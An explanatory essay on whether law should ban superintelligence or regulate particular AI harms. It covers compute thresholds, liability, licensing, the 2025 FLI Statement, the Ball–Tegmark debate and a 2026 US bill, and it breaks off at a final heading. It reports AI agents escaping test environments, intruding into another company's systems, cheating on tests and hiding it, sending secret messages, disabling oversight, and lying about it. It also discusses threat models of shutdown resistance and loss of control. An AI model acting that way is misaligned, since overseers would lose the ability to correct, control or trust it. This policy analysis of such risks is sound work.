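# Should the law ban superintelligence, or regulate particular AI harms?

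## What a rule against superintelligence risk can be aimed at

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect that people would lose control of such a system, and since 2025 campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws against building one. Others prefer rules on particular harms, or safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Much of the argument is about what a rule should apply to.

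Writers define superintelligence differently. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) calls a system "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) if it matches or beats top experts at essentially every cognitive task, and "superintelligence" only if it outperforms collective human expertise. Aguirre wants to stop both, but a law that banned only superintelligence by this definition would permit a machine as good as the best human expert in every field at once.

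No system meets either definition as of December 2026, though AI now does some intellectual work that no human had managed. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). AI does less well at office work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and research planning, and the two best scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The evaluation group METR (2026) thought it unlikely, but was unsure, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR researchers also report that the relevant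 abilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), which is a problem for any law that depends on measuring them.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If operators could not direct a model for an afternoon, that might count under the Code, but it would not be one of the severe cases.

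According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions would have to hold together for an AI system to defeat human control. The system would need the abilities to do so, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It would also need a propensity to use them that way. Finally, somebody would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing that a customer service chatbot lacks.

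The propensity can arise without anyone programming it in, because developers do not write a model's goals line by line. They reward behaviour in training, and the model can learn a goal other than the one they meant. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Researchers call a system with such unintended goals misaligned. In a weak system this is a bug, but a very capable system might hide the mismatch or resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue its goal once switched off.

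There is some laboratory evidence for loss of control, but it is limited. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. This is decent evidence that models can behave this way, but weaker evidence that they tend to, given the instruction. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The dispute is largely about forecasts for systems that do not exist yet.

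Misuse is a different problem, because there a person intends the harm and the AI is the tool. The international report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, keeps the two apart with four statements:

- A: within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
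- D: existing defences will protect us anyway.

Bengio then approximates the risk of catastrophe as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The square bracket is the probability that B, C or both come true, if the two are independent. If the police could deter every malicious user, P(B) would fall to zero and the bracket would shrink to P(C), leaving all the risk from misaligned systems. Bengio offers the formula as an exercise for experts and gives no numbers, but it explains why people who fear loss of control are unimpressed by tougher criminal law.

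The law can handle accidents and everyday harms more easily than a severe loss of control. When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or a chatbot invents a legal case, its operator can switch it off and fix it. Scams, fake intimate images and biased hiring tools have victims who can complain and sue, and regulators can learn from the cases. After a severe loss of control, there would be no chance to correct the mistake and try again. In a slower form, which Bengio and colleagues call passive, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control. That could happen without superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would not prevent it.

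### Five targets

A rule's scope is the set of systems, acts, inputs or actors it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) also includes where and when the rule applies, which matters because a company can train an AI system in one country and sell it in another. Lawmakers can aim a rule on AI risk at five main things.

| Target | Example of a rule | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
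| A harm | Identity fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. | Every AI system, and honest uses of it |
| A practice or business model | No company may sell a companion chatbot to a minor. | The same chatbot for adults |
| A class of system | Nobody may build an AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. | Any weaker system |
| An input | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. | Any model under the cap, however capable |
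| A developer | A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research must write and follow a safety plan. | AI development, subject to the duty |

A targeted rule covers a particular harm or use and leaves the underlying technology alone. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such rules can still be burdensome. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. On their reading, a firm that posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. They also point out that rules on users make little sense when the danger is an AI that blackmails or defrauds its users.

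A business-model ban prohibits a way of making money, such as selling companion chatbots to minors. It is easy to police because companies advertise what they sell. It does not cover a model that a laboratory builds but never puts on sale.

A class ban prohibits building or deploying any system of a defined kind, whatever its use. It directly addresses the fear of losing control of AI, but it is hard to apply in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments often learn what a system can do only after a developer has trained or even released it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents believe, confirming then that a system belongs to the banned class would be too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any rule that takes effect when a model shows dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for them.

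Drafters who want to ban superintelligence tend to target its precursors, meaning resources, capabilities or research aims that bring it closer and that the law can regulate before it exists. The best-known precursor is computing power. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer. They use the $1 billion line in the table to illustrate how a statute might identify frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that some of the worst failures don't belong to any one model. For example, a rival state might steal an algorithmic secret, or an insider might sabotage the company's safety systems. Companies also change more slowly than their products, so the law would need updating less often. The approach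 works as long as frontier AI stays expensive. The midsize company in Bengio's statement A would fall below the line.

What triggers a rule can differ from what the rule regulates. The EU AI Act uses computing power to pick out models for extra scrutiny, but it then requires the companies responsible for those models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### Before the harm or after it

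Lawmakers can also choose between preventing harm in advance and penalizing it afterward. A
preventive rule, such as a building code, requires or forbids something whether or not anyone has been hurt. The alternative is to make those responsible for harm pay or go to prison. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined the two approaches. Developers of the largest models would have had to submit safety plans in advance, and the attorney general could have sought damages if a failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

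After-the-fact rules don't require legislators to predict what will go wrong. They can also prevent some harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Aguirre would strengthen that incentive with strict liability, under which the developer of a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system pays for the harm the system causes, even if the developer took care. This approach is sensible for harms a company can afford to compensate. But no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Aguirre fears, and the courts may not survive to order payment.

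Acting early is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The strictest rules that act before harm are prohibitions, and they differ mostly in how they end.

A permanent ban lasts until lawmakers repeal it. A conditional ban lasts until someone meets a stated condition, such as proof that the system is safe. The October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence proposed a conditional ban. A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually for a fixed period, and lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The difference matters most when a legislature is deadlocked, because a conditional ban stays in force while a moratorium with an end date expires.

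Under licensing, a developer may build or release a system only after a regulator approves it, case by case. This reverses the usual presumption that people may build what the law does not forbid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a version in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems. The effect of licensing depends on the standard for approval. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was by August regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, which is the power of a licensing authority without a published standard. A standard can also be so high that licensing becomes a ban. Aguirre would require guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most dangerous systems, but also considers the superhuman AI that companies are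 now pursuing inherently uncontrollable, so by that reasoning nobody could qualify today.

### Speed limits and training compute

Lawmakers often find it hard to observe what they care about, so they regulate something related that they can measure. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive when it catches things it has no reason to catch, such as a careful driver doing 35 in a 30 zone on an empty road, and under-inclusive when it misses things it was meant to catch, such as a drunk driver doing 25. We keep speed limits despite these errors because police can measure speed from the roadside, and we have separate laws against drunk driving.

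AI law uses training compute as a proxy for danger, much as traffic law uses speed. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why it appeals to lawmakers. More compute has generally meant a more capable model. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, in time to prevent harm, and the firm that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. A direct test of capability would track the danger better, but it requires a model that is at least partly trained.

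However, compute is only loosely related to capability, and the relationship has been weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power to work through a question. Developers have since relied heavily on this approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many leading models at coding while almost certainly falling below the threshold in SB 1047. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the main threshold regimes, including the EU AI Act and a US executive order that has since been revoked, and found that none imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training. Fixed thresholds also become too broad as chips get cheaper, because they cover more and more ordinary models from ordinary companies.

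Heim and Koessler accept most of this, which is why they recommend compute only as a first filter. Regulators should look at any model that crosses the threshold, then use closer testing to decide what its developer has to do. If the threshold is badly placed, the developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork. Under a hard cap, the same model would be illegal, with no later stage at which to correct the mistake.

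## The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and the case against it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

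More than 800 people signed the call at its launch (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*), and about 68,000 had signed by late 2025 (*From Slaves to Synths*, 2026). The best-known signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Their reasons differed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an AI researcher at MIT, later said that Mullen saw loss of control as a national security threat, while people such as Bannon feared that American workers would end up living on handouts. Some religious leaders objected to engineers building a kind of god.

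The sentence does not define superintelligence. A note above it, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release has "most cognitive tasks" instead. The difference would matter a lot in a statute, because an AI that beat everyone at three quarters of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent under the press release's wording but not under the note's.

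Both conditions must hold before the ban ends, so it would continue despite a scientific consensus if the public remained opposed. The text does not specify who would certify the consensus or how much public support is enough. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is an odd description of a text that calls for a prohibition, but Tegmark defended the proposal in similar terms a month later.

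Two public letters in 2023 preceded the 2025 Statement. In March FLI asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, places it between the two letters because it asks for a prohibition but would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI now. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* likewise describes it as an attempt to both build a consensus and call for action. Tegmark said that FLI deliberately left the Statement vague so that people could agree on the aim before experts drafted a law.

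### What the poll asked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a poll at the same time, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as planning that can outmanoeuvre human organisations. They also read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

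Of those polled, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides them into 30% who would never allow it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. So nearly half of the 64% would reject the Statement's terms for lifting the ban. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

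Tegmark has summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That number seems to come from subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The other 95% include people who are happy for companies to develop the technology in the usual way.

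The 64% figure is more reliable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). Among respondents who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed development under current conditions, against 49% of those who scored low. But the poll is weak evidence for a ban in particular. When the pollsters offered a range of approaches, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted testing before deployment, as with pharmaceuticals. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64% support, less than regulation "like software" had. Many people evidently backed several of these approaches. They want somebody to restrain AI companies, and a class ban is one way to do that.

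### The argument in five premises

Supporters of a ban often spend most of their effort on the danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that building superintelligence causes catastrophe, but a government that decides to shut down frontier development by treaty needs a broader claim than that. A fuller argument for a class ban has five premises:

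1. Superintelligence could cause an irreversible loss of control.
2. Nobody can yet show that it would be controllable.
3. Liability after the event cannot deter or repair such a loss.
4. A list of forbidden harms cannot name every route to it.
5. Lawmakers can draw a line that keeps useful AI lawful.

If lawsuits or harm-specific rules could control the risks of superintelligence, a law milder than a ban would be enough. If nobody could define which AI systems count as superintelligence, a ban might deprive society of much of AI's benefit.

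Many of the best objections come from Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and, with Ramakrishnan, argued for regulating developers instead of models. Ball debated Tegmark in November 2025, and the host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social impact at Stanford, thinks people could not permanently lose control of a superintelligent AI. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions, and that a superintelligent one would just wait for input. Kaplan's example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to look for complex attacks. The model used what it found to cheat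 on the test, then reported its results and did not pursue any project of its own.

A supporter of the ban might be wary of taking much comfort from this, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. People can lose control of a system that has no will of its own if it follows its instructions by means they did not foresee and cannot stop. In this case they could stop it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and both companies fixed the flaws, so the incident is evidence that models will use unauthorised means to reach a goal, but not that the result would be irreversible.

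Irreversibility depends partly on whether AI could improve itself faster than people can react. Kaplan points out that improvement has limits. A browser, for example, can never fetch a page before the user asks for it. But this does not tell us whether the limit for AI is near human ability or far above it. Ball and Tegmark argued by analogy, and neither analogy settles much. Ball observed that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without any runaway process. Tegmark answered that people were part of every one of those loops and set the pace, whereas nobody sets the pace of an exploding nuclear bomb, which is over very quickly.

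In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence. If that is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do no good, and it would do little damage unless it also restricted other things.

Estimates of the risk are far apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at 0.01% "or something like that". Even a 0.01% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify a fair amount of prevention. But Ball later said he made the figure up on the spot, according to The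 Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, so it is weak evidence either way.

**Can anyone show that a superintelligence would be controllable?** Ball objected that regulators don't ask companies to prove a negative. The US aviation authority sets standards for a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and for how the manufacturer manages risk, but it does not require proof that the plane will never crash. On this view, requiring proof that a superintelligence will stay under control means requiring a kind of proof no industry could supply.

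Tegmark replied that a numerical limit on risk would be enough. Tegmark said a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and may then choose any design that meets the target. Mowshowitz also accepts that a superintelligence can never be proved safe, and asks only for a risk low enough to be worth taking. This answers Ball's point about proof. It also makes the premise look stronger, because reactor engineers know how their components fail, while AI developers have no comparable knowledge about a system smarter than they are. Tegmark cited work with MIT students on one popular plan, in which weaker AIs help people supervise stronger ones. Tegmark said the plan failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one method, and a better one may be found.

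### Why lawsuits fail at the extreme

The threat of paying damages deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost H, and the developer's assets are A. The expected damage is p × H, but the developer's expected payment is only

p × min(H, A).

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the damage it causes. In the debate, Ball imagined that someone had used an OpenAI model to cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage. A developer with $1 trillion in assets would face only 1% of the expected cost, so it would have too little reason to be careful.

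Ball raised this example even though it counts against Ball's own side. Asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct", Ball agreed that liability does not help in that case and is generally a poor solution for extreme risks, which Ball called a classic case for public policy that does not wait for a lawsuit. This is an important concession, because Ball otherwise wants courts to deal with AI's harms first. Ball must now oppose a ban without relying on the courts, by arguing that the risk is very small and other measures are better.

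The law professor Gabriel Weil has a clever proposal to make liability work for uninsurable catastrophes, which *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes. When a company causes a survivable accident of a kind associated with such a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. The company would then pay while it still existed and had money.

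A little arithmetic shows when this could work. If such warning accidents have probability q, the extra damages D must satisfy q × D = p × H, so

D = (p / q) × H.

In the example of the $100 trillion pandemic, if warning accidents are 10,000 times as likely as the pandemic, the court should add $10 billion to the damages for each accident, which a large company could pay. If they are only 100 times as likely, it should add $1 trillion, which would again bankrupt the company. So the scheme needs frequent warning accidents and courts that can recognise them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* also doubts that suitable accidents will be easy to find. An AI that hid its abilities until it could no longer be stopped would cause no warning accidents.

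Others want to use insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the model of nuclear power and would make AI developers alone liable for certain disasters, whether or not they were careless, up to a fixed cap. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover, so the cap favors developers less than it seems to, and it makes the risk easier to insure.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) considers damages of about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. That is one five-thousandth of the damage in Ball's example. The paper accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller disasters should also reduce the extinction risk, to the extent that the two share causes. Governments have often stepped in when insurers could not cover a risk, but they could not pay for extinction either.

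Liability can therefore help with catastrophes that leave a solvent defendant or follow a series of warnings. It would come too late for an irreversible loss of control, so the law should act in advance. This does not by itself justify a ban, because a licence or a safety standard also acts in advance.

### Whether a list of harms is enough

Kaplan would rather regulate what people do with AI than ban a type of AI. The law can prohibit a harmful result without predicting how it will come about. For example, a rule against overthrowing the government covers every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

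Such a rule works well for ordinary crimes, because the police can arrest the burglar afterwards, but it fails when the first violation is also the catastrophe. To enforce it in time, someone has to judge beforehand which systems might break it, which requires some idea of how they could do so. Ball said there was still no persuasive account of how AI would "mechanically" cause extinction, and counted this against the need for a ban. Supporters of a ban see the missing account as a reason not to rely on lists. They are right that a much more capable opponent could win in ways we would not foresee. But people could give the same reply about any imagined danger, so it is only convincing to those who already find the danger plausible.

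The last premise, that lawmakers can ban superintelligence without also banning useful AI, is the weakest. Kaplan was responding to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* by Miotti (2026), the head of the campaign group ControlAI. Kaplan writes that no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from today's systems, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

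Tegmark compares the Statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison is a fair defence of a one-sentence statement, but it is less help to someone drafting the law, because an employer can check a record of a child's age and no equivalent record exists for a model. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

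Tegmark also distinguishes superintelligence from tools that people can control, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human. These tools are easy to classify because each does one thing. General models are harder to classify because they already help with thousands of tasks and get better at all of them together. The draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* seems to reflect this difficulty. It would forbid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it. A ban that starts below superintelligence to leave a safety margin will also forbid some harmless and useful work.

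### Ball's machine that has solved mathematics

Ball illustrated the definition problem with a hypothetical AI that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics and advanced several sciences, perhaps by a century's worth of progress in a decade. It also speeds up AI research, and it is a better coder and legal reasoner than any human. Ball expected such a system by roughly 2030 and thought it could exist without posing the dangers Tegmark fears.

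A ban would probably cover Ball's machine under the press release's wording, "most cognitive tasks". Under the note's "essentially all", the machine might escape, because a lawyer could argue that it was still worse than people at persuasion or at running a company. The note's wording spares more useful systems, but it could also spare a dangerous one. Ball and Tegmark disagree about whether the machine is harmless. It speeds up AI research, which is how Tegmark expects people to lose control of AI, so it is not clearly an example of a harmless system that a ban would catch by mistake.

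Ball suspected that legislators would set the limit by intuition, looking at GPT-5, allowing GPT-6 and deciding that GPT-7 was too scary.

Tegmark said the law would be quite easy to write and would not need to define superintelligence "at all". Congress could instead create an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies sell them. If credible experts thought a system could cause harm, the company would have to show that the harms were acceptably small. For a very powerful system, it would also have to show that it could keep the system under control. Independent experts with no financial stake would decide whether the company had met these requirements.

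Tegmark's model is drug regulation, and his example is thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it would have been foolish to respond by banning medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators require companies to supply evidence from trials that look for side effects in general. Tegmark would also sort AI systems into classes, as regulators do with drugs. Translation software would face very light requirements, while a state-of-the-art system for designing DNA would get more scrutiny.

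Ball noticed at once that the position had changed from a ban to a licensing regime. Tegmark agreed that the regime was modelled on the licensing of other technology.

Ball also objected that a regulator of something as general as AI would attract every complaint about it. He said he would not worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because a harmless model would pass unanimously. But a real regulator would include union representatives and other interested parties, who might block a good model because it would eliminate jobs. The varied motives of the Statement's signatories give this objection weight. Tegmark accepted that the danger was real and proposed starting with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government.

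Ball also worried that regulators lock in today's assumptions. The FDA tests drugs on large groups because its founders thought a disease was the same in every patient. But cancer differs from one person to the next, Ball said, and a system built around average results is badly suited to personalized treatments. Still, Ball did not want to abolish the FDA. Tegmark reasonably argued that a flawed regulator may be better than none.

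### Who would be allowed to do the research

The Statement's conditions require scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, which they can only do if someone studies it. Ball argued that studying it would require building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that work, and it would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. Ball's main nightmare about AI is tyranny, which Ball thought a licensing regime would make more likely.

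This means Ball objects more to the conditional ban than to a permanent one. Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that a plain "we shouldn't do this ever" would have met with silence. This surprised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the authors added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

One answer is that a race could also end in a monopoly. *The perpetual technological cage*, by another signatory, argues that unless superintelligence comes about through global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. The first company to build a controllable superintelligence would have no obvious reason to let its rivals build their own. Avoiding a ban therefore does not protect against a monopoly, though this doesn't make the one Ball describes any safer. A better answer would be to study control on weaker systems, which many laboratories can do at once. It is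 unclear whether the results would carry over to a much stronger system, and Ball's argument is strongest if they would not.

A ban in one country would also leave its rivals free to continue. Ball doubted that other governments would cooperate and said that slowing down alone would be a large disadvantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports that the American Enterprise Institute made the same point by citing Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment, shortly after the Statement. The paper itself uses game theory to question the assumption that stopping is against a state's interest. Tegmark similarly distinguished a race for economic and military power, which a country can win with controllable tools, from a race to release something nobody can control. He said the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build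 a machine that might overthrow it.

### Learning from experience

Ball wants safety standards to come from experience using a technology. In the usual American sequence, companies build a technology and people find out what goes wrong. Courts deal with the first injuries, engineers agree on better practice, and governments eventually write that practice into law. Cars got seat belts this way. Standards drawn up before anyone has that experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome.

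Tegmark replied that regulating after accidents was a good method for cars and remains a good one for most AI, but that it assumes society will survive the accidents. He gave the example of hydrogen bombs, which nobody proposes to sell to the public and regulate only after the first accident.

Ball thought standards for general AI models would develop over the next decade or longer. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball said "Maybe. Yes." A month later, Ball told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, and that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". These views are consistent only if early versions of superintelligence are safe enough to learn from, which Ball believes and Tegmark doesn't.

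Ball's own record is the best argument for waiting. In 2024 Ball opposed California's SB 1047 because it was not clear that larger models would soon be able to help with biological or cyber attacks. Then OpenAI released o1, whose step-by-step reasoning brought large gains in biology, mathematics and hacking. Ball changed position, as The Cognitive Revolution records, and supported a narrower California bill, SB 53, the next year. A law followed the evidence by about a year, and no catastrophe happened in between. It is unclear whether loss of control would also give a year's warning. Ball was also open to agreed tests for the dangers that concern Tegmark, and thought that laboratories would probably run them without a law.

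Ball would guard against biological attacks with controls in the physical world. A model is only information, which is very hard to regulate, but a terrorist who has designed a virus on a computer still needs someone to make its DNA. Governments can require DNA synthesis companies to check each order for dangerous sequences, and can control access to high-security laboratories. Ball worked on such policies in the White House, and they are part of a wider case for making society more resilient.

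Tegmark had already brought up biology for a different purpose. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, for instance to see whether it could spread through the air. The US government restricts this research in advance, which Tegmark thinks is right because no laboratory could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause. AI companies hope to build systems that improve themselves. Tegmark calls this digital gain-of-function research, and no comparable rule applies to the companies.

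Both are right about different dangers. DNA screening is an excellent measure against a person who misuses AI to make a virus. It works whichever model the person used, including a foreign one, and doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. But an AI that escaped human control through computer networks would not need to order DNA. The nearest physical chokepoint for that danger is the data centre. Miotti would use satellites to look for large data centres, but Kaplan objects that these may just as well be streaming films.

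### Whether licensing abandons the ban

At the end of the debate, Ball remarked that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the Statement. Tegmark had mostly defended an FDA for AI. As written, the Statement prohibits a class of system, whereas Tegmark's regulator would consider the evidence on each system and could approve any of them.

For now, though, licensing might have the same result as a ban. Tegmark expected the new regulator to slow down little except the race to superintelligence, for which "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet". He was willing to wait 20 years for one if necessary. A licence that nobody can qualify for amounts to a ban, as does Aguirre's demand for guarantees. Russell's description of the Statement as a safety requirement makes more sense on this reading.

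Licensing does handle a badly drafted definition better than a ban. If a legislature bans superintelligence and its definition covers Ball's mathematical machine, the machine is illegal however safe it is. Under licensing, its developer could show the regulator that people can control it. But somebody would still have to make the judgement Ball thought impossible to write into a statute. Experts would decide which systems need to be proved controllable and how much proof is enough. "Plausible experts think it could cause harm" is a very low bar, and a regulator who took it literally could demand this proof for almost any model.

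A licence carries out the Statement's ban only if the developer needs it before training. Tegmark's comparison with reactors implies a licence before construction, and he once said that no one should build superintelligence before people can control it. But drug approval comes before sale, and his minimal requirement would apply only before a company launches its product. By then, the developer may have been running the system for months. If the danger is that a superintelligence escapes from its developer, approval before sale comes too late.

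Even then, Tegmark's scheme would not meet the Statement's second condition, strong public buy-in. Independent experts would decide, and the public would have no say in whether anyone builds a superintelligence that the experts consider safe.

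## A US bill that bans systems by capability

Two members of Congress have since drafted a law that would ban superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their ban is permanent. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, building it would remain a crime until Congress changed the law. This avoids one of Ball's objections to the Statement, that an approved group could gain a monopoly on the research, because nobody would be allowed to do it. But a permanent ban also gives up any benefits of superintelligence, and only a minority of Americans in FLI's poll favored one.

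The sponsors rely heavily on the OpenAI incident that Kaplan played down. According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, over 1,000 AI agents reached the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI didn't find out for nearly two weeks. According to the Axios article *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' wishes. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions. Still, these agents were far from superintelligent, and people regained control.

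The press release also cites the companies' own promises in support of the bill. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill is stricter than the promises its sponsors say they are holding the companies to, because each company promised to stop only until it had adequate safeguards, and no safeguard would lift the ban.

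### What the bill would prohibit

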